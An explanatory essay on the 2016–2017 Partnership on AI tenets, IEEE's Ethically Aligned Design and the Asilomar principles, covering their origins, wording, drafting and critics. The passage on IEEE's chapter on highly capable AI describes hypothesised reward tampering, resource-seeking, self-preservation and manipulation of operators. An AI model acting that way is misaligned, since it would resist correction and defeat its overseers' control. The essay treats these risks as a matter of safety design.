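# The Partnership on AI, IEEE Ethically Aligned Design and the Asilomar AI Principles: why they arose in 2016–2017 and what they produced

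## How the three initiatives were set up

Between April 2016 and January 2017, three groups began writing ethical commitments for artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing concerned with machines that can perform tasks such as recognising speech, translating text or playing strategy games. One was the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards. Another was the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several of the world's largest technology companies set up. The third was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles. Following any of these commitments was voluntary, because none of the three groups could make law.

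The three initiatives were set up during a period of rapid progress in deep learning. A deep-learning system is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units and loosely inspired by the brain. Programmers supply many examples instead of writing rules for the task, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives good answers. According to Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, the method had by 2016 greatly improved translation, image recognition and speech recognition, and it was behind voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri.

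The best-known system of that year was AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. It played Go, a Chinese board game with far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and estimate which side was ahead, so it had to search only a small part of the game. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

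### Principles, standards and laws

A principle states an aim, such as making AI systems transparent. An organisation can endorse it with almost no effort, and outsiders have no agreed way to tell whether the organisation has kept to it.

A standard is a published technical specification that turns an aim into requirements concrete enough for an engineer to build to and, in some cases, for an inspector to check. For example, the measures IEEE listed for its transparency project included an event data recorder in a self-driving car, much like the flight recorder in an aircraft. Adopting a standard is normally voluntary, though a customer can require it in a contract and a legislature can require it by statute.

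A law binds everyone within its reach, whether they agreed to it or not, and a regulator or a court can punish a breach.

IEEE's first text, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), carries a notice that it is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD", and a separate disclaimer says it should not be read as a code of conduct. The Partnership on AI promised "best practices", which can be more specific than principles, but the companies behind it described no formal procedure for approving them and no test of whether a member complied.

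### The IEEE Global Initiative, April 2016

A standards body brings engineers, companies and other interested parties together to agree on specifications, so that a laptop from one manufacturer can connect to a router from another. The IEEE Standards Association, IEEE's standards arm, wrote the Wi-Fi standard. In 2016 the association had more than 1,100 standards in force and over 500 in development, and IEEE had more than 400,000 members in over 160 countries.

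On 5 April 2016 IEEE announced a Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems, after informal work that had begun in late 2015. IEEE has since changed the full name more than once, and the usual short form is "IEEE Global Initiative". The Standards Association ran it under the Industry Connections programme, in which people work through ideas that may later become standards without yet having to follow the formal standards procedure.

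Raja Chatila chaired the initiative, and John Havens was its executive director. The IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Now Available Ethically Aligned Design First Edition* identifies Chatila as a past president of that society. Konstantinos Karachalios, the Standards Association's managing director, spoke for the initiative at its launch. He gave two reasons for the launch in IEEE Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*. IEEE wanted to get beyond both fear and uncritical admiration of the new machines, and to show that attention to ethical values would help innovation while reducing the fear. He did not name any particular danger that people feared.

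The initiative was to write a guidance document for technologists, which became *Ethically Aligned Design*, and its members were to propose new standards to IEEE. The first draft of the document came out for public comment on 13 December 2016, a little over eight months after the launch. By then IEEE had approved three standards projects: P7000, on a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design; P7001, on transparency; and P7002, on data privacy. Approval only allowed working groups to start drafting the standards, which were still years from completion.

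Anyone could join, as an individual or on behalf of an organisation, and the organisers also invited people. One was Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, who became co-chair of the committee on general principles. In Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), he wrote that most meetings took place by phone, on a very demanding timetable, and that the members first met in person in The Hague in August. Besides engineers, he met philosophers, lawyers, social scientists, diplomats and people from the United Nations, the US State Department and the World Economic Forum there. He estimated that about 40% of those present were women.

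Over a hundred people contributed to the first draft of Ethically Aligned Design, in eight committees on subjects ranging from personal data to autonomous weapons. Membership was open, but IEEE acknowledged that most contributors came from North America and Europe. They wrote as individuals, so their participation did not commit their employers to anything. More than 250 people worked on the second draft a year later.

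### The Partnership on AI, September 2016

On 28 September 2016, at the New York headquarters of IBM's Watson division, Amazon, DeepMind/Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft announced that they would create a nonprofit, the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. According to the press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the partnership would advance public understanding of AI and work out best practices. Its members would also research subjects such as fairness, privacy, reliability and collaboration between people and machines, and publish the results under an open licence. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) that the companies wanted a forum for open discussion and new models of "collaboration and accountability".

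The idea had come out of conversations among research scientists at the five companies, and most of its public representatives also came from research. Ralf Herbrich directed machine learning at Amazon. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, ran Facebook's AI research. Francesca Rossi worked on AI ethics at IBM, and Eric Horvitz headed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. Suleyman represented DeepMind, and *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) also lists Greg Corrado for Google. Horvitz and Suleyman served as interim co-chairs.

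The planned board had ten seats. Each of the five companies would hold one, with Google and DeepMind counted as one company, and people from universities and nonprofits would hold the other five. Horvitz said that the organisation would be "fiercely independent", according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. The companies pledged to fund it for several years but did not disclose how much they would give. At launch, the independence was still only a promise, because the outside directors had not yet joined and all the funding came from the companies whose conduct the best practices would cover. Those companies were also competing hard with one another. The day after the launch, Microsoft announced a new group of 5,000 people to develop AI technologies and products.

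The founders added that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies." eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* reported this with the qualification "for the moment at least". The Partnership has since kept to that description, though in its *Frequently Asked Questions* it offers itself as a resource to policymakers, for example through its research. The pledge covered only the new organisation, leaving each member company free to lobby.

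Apple was missing from the launch. Horvitz told reporters that talks were under way and that Apple was enthusiastic (SiliconANGLE, *Tech giants form partnership to promote ethical AI development*, 2016). Apple joined on 27 January 2017. Tom Gruber, who led development of Siri, said in a statement that taking part would benefit Apple, its customers and the industry (Vanian, *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, 2017). The Partnership called Apple a founding member and said the company had been involved since before the first announcement, which is why its own accounts differ on the number of founders. Its FAQ lists six companies, including Apple, while its tenth-anniversary page, *Progress Through Partnership*, lists the original five.

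Apple's arrival enlarged the board to twelve. The Partnership named all the directors on the same day, in a statement that MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) reprinted in full. Corrado, Gruber, Herbrich, Horvitz, LeCun and Rossi held the company seats. The six independent directors were:

- Dario Amodei of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory (he later co-founded Anthropic);
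- Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society;
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley;
- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union;
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, a large philanthropic funder;
- Jason Furman, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics.

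All twelve directors had equal votes, and they first met in San Francisco on 3 February. Because there were as many independent directors as company directors, neither group could pass a proposal without at least one vote from the other.

The bylaws still require equal numbers of directors from for-profit and not-for-profit organisations. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes two further protections. The organisation's main corporate funding counts as general support, which companies cannot earmark for particular projects, and directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude. Neither rule addresses the more basic dependence of the early years, when multi-year grants from the six companies supported the organisation.

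### The Asilomar conference, January 2017

FLI was founded in 2014 and had no members to represent or products to sell. It gained influence by bringing people together and funding research. Its first conference, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, brought together AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers and ethicists. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers admitted no media and that participants could not share anyone's remarks without permission. FLI, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, provided funding and organisational support. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had given FLI $10 million for a research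 programme on keeping AI beneficial.

FLI presented the Asilomar meeting, Beneficial AI 2017, as the sequel. A workshop for researchers with FLI grants opened on 3 January, and the main conference ran from 5 to 8 January. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the sponsors as Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project (a grant-making organisation) and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. The scientific organising committee had seven members: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of FLI; the economist Erik Brynjolfsson; the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Bart Selman and Peter Norvig, who was Google's director of research; and Horvitz and Rossi, whose Partnership had gone public just over three months earlier.

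Anyone could sign up for the IEEE initiative, but FLI calls its conferences "invite-only" in its *Asilomar AI Principles*. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, put the number of participants at 150. Those from industry included Musk, LeCun, Gruber, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, and Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the philosopher David Chalmers, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch also took part. Several participants had warned for years that advanced AI might escape human control, including Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All three founders of the Cambridge centre spoke or sat on panels, according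 to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

On Friday, participants discussed the economy and how automation would affect incomes and work. On Saturday morning they discussed whether and when anyone would build human-level AI, and in the afternoon they turned to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Sunday covered law, policy and ethics. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to find out whether the AI community shared a vision for the technology, as it explained in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The 23 principles were its answer, but FLI had chosen the participants, so they could speak for only part of the field.

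### Three explanations

An engineering body, a group of competing companies and a charity concerned about catastrophe all took up the same kind of work within about nine months. There are three main explanations. The first is that deep learning had begun to work well enough, in enough products, that the people building it could no longer put off the ethical questions. The second is that the three groups were responding to public worry and the threat of regulation, and hoped to calm the public and show that the field could govern itself before governments stepped in. The third is that AI safety advocates, who had argued before 2016 that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, brought about the initiatives by persuading leading researchers, gathering them in one place and funding the work.

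## What the three documents say and how they were written

The Partnership's tenets and the Asilomar principles take a few minutes to read. The first draft of Ethically Aligned Design runs to 136 pages.

### The Partnership's tenets

The five founding companies issued the tenets at the launch, four months before the board had any outside directors. Members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" eight commitments, and Partnership on AI's *Tenets* lists them in this order:

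1. Members will seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible.
2. They will educate the public, listen to it, and ask people with a stake in AI for feedback on the Partnership's work.
3. They commit themselves to open research and discussion on the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI.
4. They believe that AI research and development should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders.
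5. They will include representatives of business, so that the Partnership understands the concerns of particular industries.
6. They will work to maximise the benefits of AI and address its "potential challenges". This tenet has five parts, on privacy and security, the interests of everyone affected, the social responsibility of researchers, the reliability of the technology, and opposition to uses that would violate international conventions or human rights.
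7. They believe that people should be able to understand how AI systems operate, "for purposes of explaining the technology".
8. They will strive for cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

Most of these verbs describe effort. A company that seeks, strives or endeavours to reach a result has kept its word even if it never reaches it. Tenets 4 and 7 commit members to even less, because they begin "We believe", and a member can hold a belief without acting on it. Tenet 4 contains the strongest word in the text, "accountable", but does not specify what stakeholders could do if a company gave an inadequate account of its actions.

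Tenet 3 of the Partnership on AI promises openness only in research on the implications of AI, so a member can keep its models, data and product research secret. An outsider could readily check only tenet 5, by looking at who has joined.

The last part of tenet 6 comes closest to a prohibition. It includes the phrase "do no harm", and Xconomy reported that some of the tenets borrow from the Hippocratic Oath and Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Its standard is existing international law, though, and in 2016 no convention specifically banned autonomous weapons. The reference to human rights is broader. A critic could cite it against a member that sold surveillance tools to a repressive government, although "opposing" such uses might mean refusing to build the tools or only speaking against them.

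The tenets do not mention fairness, but Partnership on AI's *About Us* lists "fairness and inclusivity" among the subjects for best practices. So members planned to study fairness but did not commit to it.

An organisation needs the board's approval to become a partner, and a company also makes an annual contribution. The Partnership on AI describes no procedure for checking a partner's conduct against the tenets, but its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) credits its community with helping to uphold them.

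### Ethically Aligned Design, version 1

Each of IEEE's eight committees wrote its own chapter. The IEEE summary lists 59 issues: twelve on methods for research and design, eleven on autonomous weapons, nine on economic and humanitarian questions, eight on personal data, seven on building values into machines, and four each on general principles, law and highly capable AI.

For each issue in a chapter, a committee gives some background, makes one or more "candidate recommendations" and adds further reading. One issue in the methods chapter is the lack of an independent review organisation. The committee gives the example of Jibo, a companion robot whose makers promised that it could watch the owner's children. No outside body could give such a robot a seal of approval or limit its use. The committee therefore recommends an international body to check whether products meet ethical criteria,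 both at launch and as they change afterwards. It cites the lawyer Andrew Tutt's proposal for an algorithm regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

Some issues are questions, such as how a person can define and organise personal data. Others are complaints, including "Ethics is not part of degree programs" and a call for more members from developing countries in the IEEE initiative. The economics committee listed the worry that any AI policy may slow innovation.

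IEEE called the recommendations candidates because the members had not necessarily agreed on them. It also stated in its disclaimers that being listed on a committee did not imply endorsement of that committee's text. The draft is therefore better evidence of what these experts wanted to discuss than of what they jointly believed. IEEE took public comments until 6 March 2017.

The chapter on highly capable AI covers superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is competent across a wide range of tasks. It is seven pages long and is the most technical treatment of the subject in the three texts. The committee started from the danger of a badly specified goal. For example, a system that learns by earning rewards might find a way to control the reward signal instead of doing its task. Citing Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, the committee added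 that a sufficiently capable system would probably try to acquire resources and preserve itself whatever its goal was, unless its designers had specifically discouraged this.

The committee recommended that research teams make advanced systems easier to understand, test them in secure environments, and ensure that operators can shut a system down or modify it without resistance. It also urged teams to think about safety early, and gave the programming language C as an example of why. C's designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This saved memory but made it easy for programs to write past the end of the space reserved for the text, and attackers have exploited that weakness ever since. The committee thought safety could be just as hard to add to a capable AI system after it has been built.

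The committee wanted such systems to be "safe by design", so that operators would need restrictions and monitors only as a backup. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators would not meet this standard, even if restrictions prevented it from manipulating them. The committee also proposed review boards of impartial experts, which would follow a project from the start and review it again at events chosen in advance, such as rapid self-improvement. It suggested that the Partnership on AI might help develop standards for these boards.

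IEEE published the First Edition in 2019 without this chapter or the one on autonomous weapons. In the acknowledgements, IEEE attributes the omission to "timing reasons", explaining that the chapters still had to complete their review and might be included later or published elsewhere. A chapter on extended reality (virtual and augmented reality) was missing for the same reason, so IEEE did not single out the two most contentious subjects. But the chapters on those two subjects had existed in draft since December 2016, as had others that IEEE included, and "timing" does not explain why their review took longer.

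### The 23 Asilomar principles

FLI arranged the principles in three groups. Principles 1 to 5 concern research: its goal should be beneficial intelligence, investors should also fund work on beneficial use, researchers and policymakers should talk to each other, researchers should cooperate and trust one another, and teams should not cut corners on safety to win a race.

Principles 6 to 18, on ethics and values, cover the widest range of topics, including safety, explanations when AI causes harm or plays a part in court decisions, the responsibility of designers, the alignment of AI with human values, privacy, the sharing of benefits, and human control. Under Principle 17, those who control highly advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes on which a society depends. Principle 18 is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided.

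Principles 19 to 23, the longer-term group, deal with AI far more powerful than any that existed in 2017. They include planning for catastrophic risks and placing strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* ends with the principle that superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

Nearly all the principles use "should". Only the three on personal liberty, planning for risks and self-improving systems use "must". Few principles name anyone who has to act. Principle 15, for example, calls for broad sharing of the prosperity AI creates, but leaves open whether companies, governments or someone else should do the sharing.

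### How FLI and the participants chose them

The Future of Life Institute first reviewed existing reports on AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. It then merged overlapping ideas into a set of draft principles. Before the meeting, it surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additions, and it revised the list substantially.

At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They wrote several new principles, improved existing ones, and in some cases produced competing wordings of a single principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version. A principle made the final list only if at least 90% of participants supported it.

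This account comes from a web page that FLI has edited. The page is dated 18 January 2017 but describes the principles as having "since become" one of the most influential sets of their kind, which nobody could have known that month. Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes a passage from the original, now missing from the page, in which the organisers call the conference "extraordinarily inspiring". The threshold is better supported, because the technology site Gizmodo and New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* both reported it after the conference.

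The 90% figure covers only FLI's invited participants, and FLI does not say how many of them voted. It also applies to each principle separately. If all 150 participants reported by IIIM voted, up to 15 could have rejected any one principle without removing it. Across the 23 principles, that allows 345 rejections, or more than two per participant.

A high threshold also favours wording that few people can object to. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, discussed the principles and asked, "Who can object to the safety one?" Lin signed them, but he thought that several depended on undefined words.

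One of these words was "commensurate", in the principle that efforts to reduce a risk should match its expected impact. Expected impact is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. Lin gave the example of a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but has a one in a hundred million chance of happening. If it killed the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected toll would be 75 deaths. If the calculation also includes everyone who would otherwise have lived in the future, the expected toll can be enormous, however unlikely the event. Two people could therefore accept the principle but disagree completely about how much to spend on reducing a risk.

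Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, defended the vagueness, telling Gizmodo he hoped people would interpret the goal of beneficial intelligence in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools. That is a reasonable aim for a first statement, but it makes the high level of agreement less informative.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also signed with misgivings. Principle 19, "capability caution", advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, given the lack of consensus. Weld agreed with it as a scientist, but in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* he said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that AI would very soon reach superhuman general intelligence. He considered this a distraction from more urgent problems, such as job losses and terrorists misusing AI.

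Taken literally, the principle contains no prediction about timing. Weld was objecting to what it implied, and he had met a number of participants who believed the implication. He judged a system's immediate danger more by its autonomy and power to act than by its intelligence. His example was Knight Capital's trading software, which was far less intelligent than AlphaGo and lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

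Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, backed the same principle for almost the opposite reason. He argued that AI safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case. Both men signed the principles, according to FLI.

### The objection about who was in the room

The conference took its setting and much of its format from a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering. Scientists often cite that meeting as a model of responsible self-regulation. Stilgoe points out in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that the researchers who set its agenda were the ones the rules would govern.

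Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, make a similar objection to the AI meeting. They argue that an invitation-only conference lets the people who develop a technology set the terms of debate and leaves the public to receive the results. They describe a follow-up to the DNA meeting, held 25 years later and attended by many of the original organisers. The participants concluded that the 1975 model no longer worked, partly because commercial interests had undermined the case for scientists governing themselves. That conclusion applies more strongly to AI in 2017, when some of the leading researchers worked for the largest companies in the world. Blue and Hogan mistakenly put attendance at the AI meeting at more than 1,000; it was smaller, which strengthens their objection.

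Aguirre came closest to replying when he told Gizmodo that the organisers wanted a very diverse set of participants, but also wanted "to ground the process in the expert knowledge of the AI developers", who understand what the systems can do. FLI had indeed invited economists, lawyers and human-rights advocates. This is a good argument for including developers, especially on technical subjects such as self-improving systems. It is less convincing for principles on who should share in the wealth AI creates or which values machines should follow, because developers have no special expertise in those areas. Lin told Gizmodo that participants had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values are.

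Lin offered a better defence of the list, which he saw as a "meta-analysis" that combined the best of earlier proposals from IEEE, Stanford University and the White House. On that view, some people who were not at the conference did contribute, because FLI drew on documents they had helped to write.

### What the texts share and where they differ

The wording supports Lin. Principle 14, that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", repeats the Partnership's first tenet almost exactly. Principle 4 repeats most of the eighth tenet, with "transparency" in place of "openness". IEEE's committee on general principles had written that AI systems must be verifiably "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". Principle 6 uses the same phrase but changes "must" to "should" and limits verification to cases where it is "applicable and feasible". The final principle, on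 superintelligence, closely follows a sentence by Bostrom that IEEE's committee on AGI had quoted a few weeks earlier.

The dates are consistent with FLI borrowing phrases, but people who worked on more than one text could also have carried them across. Francesca Rossi, for example, represented IBM in the Partnership, chaired an IEEE committee and helped to organise Asilomar. Either way, agreement among the three texts does not amount to three independent judgements.

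The table compares them by theme. Numbers in brackets refer to tenets or principles.

| Theme | Partnership tenets | Ethically Aligned Design, version 1 | Asilomar principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Robust and reliable technology within "secure constraints" (6) | Verifiable safety throughout a system's life; "safe by design" for highly capable AI | Safety throughout a system's life, verifiable where feasible (6) |
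| Fairness | No mention; respect for the interests of those affected (6) | Biases that disadvantage some groups; special care for vulnerable people | No principle on bias; human dignity and rights (11), shared benefits (14) |
| Transparency | Systems that people can understand (7) | New standards with testable levels of transparency | Explanations for harm (7) and for court decisions (8) |
| Jobs | Research on economic implications (3) | Effects on employment; retraining | Research on income and purpose (2); shared prosperity (15) |
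| Weapons | No mention; opposition to breaches of conventions or human rights (6) | A full chapter; meaningful human control and audit trails | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons (18) |
| Racing between developers | No mention; a culture of cooperation (8) | No separate issue; sharing of safety research | Cooperation to avoid cutting corners (5) |
| Superintelligence | No mention | A seven-page chapter | Strict control of self-improving systems (22); benefit for all humanity (23) |
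| Enforcement | None | None for the document; proposals for review boards and independent certification | None |

In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) looked for common ground among six documents, which contained 47 principles in total. Three were the Asilomar principles, the Partnership's tenets and the general principles from the second draft of Ethically Aligned Design. The others were the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers and five principles from a committee of the UK House of Lords.

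The researchers found that most of the 47 principles fitted the four traditional principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (leaving people the power to decide) and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which means being able to understand how a system works and to identify who is responsible for it.

The result is a useful index to the documents and shows that they discuss many of the same concerns, but it is weaker evidence that they agree on what anyone should do. Under "justice", for example, one text may call for removing bias and another for sharing wealth, and a company could do either without the other. The reduction also removes qualifying words, so "we will strive" and "must" count equally. Some of the overlap probably comes from copying, since FLI's text shares phrases with the other two.

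### Transparency, from a value to a requirement

Explicability is a good test of how far each text goes. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist and the cyclist's family wants to know why.

The Partnership's seventh tenet is of little help to people who want a particular decision explained, because it does not require such an explanation. Its members consider it important for people to understand AI systems "for purposes of explaining the technology", and a carmaker could satisfy that with a clear general article about how its software works.

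Principle 7 of the Asilomar list applies directly to the crash. It states that it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm, but it doesn't specify who may investigate, how quickly, or what data the manufacturer has to keep. Principle 8 adds that when an AI system takes part in a judicial decision, a competent human authority should be able to audit the system's explanation.

Bill Hibbard refused to sign the list and called these two principles "much too narrow" in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017). He had attended FLI's 2015 conference, but FLI did not invite him to Asilomar. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and methods of every advanced system because he expected many effects of AI to be too subtle for people to notice. Principle 7 does not help someone who does not know that harm has occurred. Hibbard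 answered the objection that disclosure would help malicious developers by arguing that they would still need large amounts of data and computing power, which would also make their systems possible to detect.

IEEE's committee on general principles came closest to something an engineer could build. The committee called a system transparent if people can find out how and why it made a given decision. It identified the people who need this information (users, certifiers, accident investigators, courts and the wider public) and noted that their needs differ. The owner of a household robot might press a "why-did-you-do-that button" and hear an explanation. A certifier would want to see the algorithms and how the developers had verified them. An accident investigator would need a secure record of what the sensors detected and the software's state.

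The committee recommended new standards with measurable levels of transparency, and IEEE's project P7001 took up that task. A standard might require the car to store its sensor readings and internal states securely. An inspector could test this by driving the car, opening the recorder and checking that the data are complete. The family's investigator would then have a record to examine.

That requirement is still narrower than the committee's definition. A recording of everything inside a deep neural network is a huge set of numbers, and an investigator may not be able to tell from them why the car failed to brake. IEEE's methods committee acknowledged this problem and advised engineers to use such "black-box" components only with great caution, and to look for indirect ways to validate results where the process remained opaque. Weld wished the Asilomar participants had spent more time on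 the subject. He thought it was an open question how explainable anyone could make these systems, because every explanation depends on simplifying assumptions and different audiences need different ones.

The 2019 First Edition increased the committee's general principles from four to eight. Seven use "shall", the verb IEEE standards reserve for mandatory requirements. Only the transparency principle uses "should": the basis of a decision "should always be discoverable".

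## The view that advances in AI prompted them

People who helped set up the three initiatives have often cited advances in AI as the reason for them. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Vermont legislators in 2021 that the Asilomar meeting was a response to a "recent explosion of capability and adoption". Eric Horvitz told Xconomy in September 2016 that AI had for five to seven years been at an "inflection point", a stage at which progress speeds up sharply. He said that research on the social and ethical effects had not kept pace, and that this was part of the impetus for the Partnership on AI. In a letter to prospective partners, Horvitz and Suleyman wrote that the field's successes had brought new concerns about safety, fairness and jobs.

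Konstantinos Karachalios, one of IEEE's leaders, made a similar case in its launch announcement. He argued that ethics deserved priority because machines were increasingly helping people with "critical and sensitive tasks". He later wrote for IEEE Standards University that the engineers' tradition of building things well was no longer enough "in the age of intelligent machines".

### From better systems to common practice

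This explanation starts with improvements in AI systems. Horvitz told a US Senate subcommittee in November 2016 that commerce, science and entertainment had moved online and produced huge amounts of data, while storage had become cheaper, computers faster and learning algorithms better (*Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Deep neural networks were decades old, but around 2009 researchers found them surprisingly accurate at recognising patterns when they had enough data to learn from.

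Companies then put the methods into products. Horvitz's examples included spoken translation in Skype and the computer vision that helped to steer Tesla's cars. Investors followed, and Parloff reported that AI start-ups had raised more than $7.5 billion since 2011, over $6 billion of it since 2014. Competition also made companies hurry. Horvitz told Xconomy that a company with slightly better algorithms gets more attention, and he called this "fuel" for the industry.

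Once AI products were in use, researchers faced harms that they had not had to consider in the laboratory. In KPBS's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said everyone in the field already knew that a learning algorithm will find whatever patterns its data contain, including stereotypes. He said this had become a much bigger issue because the algorithms were now making important decisions about people's lives.

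Horvitz gave the senators the example of models that advise judges on bail. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, and so arrest its residents more often for the same conduct, a model trained on the arrest records will rate defendants from that district as riskier. A judge who relies on the model will then keep more of them in jail. Horvitz told Xconomy that designers often do not realise their data are biased until somebody points to a bad decision. He also said that methods for explaining a system's conclusions were far behind methods for producing them, so a doctor might learn that a patient was at high risk of infection but not why.

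Some failures of AI were already well known when the Partnership launched. KPBS listed a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting offensive messages, a crash that killed a Tesla driver after the car's autopilot failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky, and accusations of racism and sexism against Google's advertising algorithms.

Finally, rivals find a shared interest in common practices. Kambhampati said that companies had sometimes had to make up their own best practices. A company working alone repeats what others have already done, and if it delays a product to check for bias, it may lose customers to a competitor that does not. A fatal accident can also damage trust in every company's products. Agreed practices would help with all these problems, and companies could adopt some of them without settling the hardest moral questions. Horvitz gave the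 example of a self-driving car that must put either its passengers or other people at risk. He told Xconomy that even if nobody could agree on what the car should do, the industry might agree on how the car should make its built-in trade-offs clear and whether people could change them.

Concerns beyond AI's capabilities also shaped the Partnership. Ralf Herbrich of Amazon said at the launch that it would "improve customer trust", which is a concern about public opinion as well as the technology. Commercial caution also affected the tenets. Horvitz felt free to make decisions for Microsoft, but he sensed that lawyers at some of the other companies were checking what the wording meant for business.

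### A single shock or a gradual build-up

This explanation has two versions. In one, AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 shocked the people in charge into taking AI's effects seriously. In the other, speech, vision and driving systems spread gradually until the problems were too common to ignore.

The case that AlphaGo's victory prompted these initiatives is stronger than it may look. IEEE announced its initiative three weeks after the match ended. On the day AlphaGo secured the match, Le Roux (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, reported that experts believed AI was advancing faster than most people had thought and that humans needed to keep it under control. Some of the later organisers were paying close attention. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told the institute that the result was another sign of progress "faster than even many experts anticipated".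 Stuart Russell thought the techniques might be more powerful than researchers had believed. According to FLI's *The Human Dethroning Continues*, he, Bart Selman and Francesca Rossi had already discussed the meaning of AlphaGo's first success in January. All three later helped to organise Asilomar.

The founders' explanations mostly support the gradual version. Horvitz told NPR's Sydell that people expect a big disruption "all of a sudden", although many of the advances had been going on for years. He also told the Senate that famous victories, such as that of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion, had given the impression that AI moves in "large jumps", when research had produced a steady stream of innovations. Suleyman did not mention AlphaGo in his launch statement, even though his own company had built it. The Guardian's *'Partnership on AI' formed by Google, Facebook, Amazon,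 IBM and Microsoft* (2016) mentioned it only as background on DeepMind. Aguirre's phrase is harder to place, because an "explosion" is sudden but "adoption" fits voice assistants much better than a program that played Go.

The launch statements don't mention AlphaGo, but that is weak evidence against this view by itself. Companies that wanted to reassure the public had little reason to remind people that a machine had defeated a human champion. Horvitz worked for a competitor of Google, and steady progress probably sounded less alarming to senators than sudden jumps.

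A stronger objection to the idea that the shock of AlphaGo's match prompted these initiatives is that IEEE's informal work and FLI's first conference both came before it. Google had also promised to create an AI ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, although The Guardian reported that two and a half years later it was unclear whether the board had ever met. AlphaGo may have sped up the work or made it easier to recruit people, but it did not start it.

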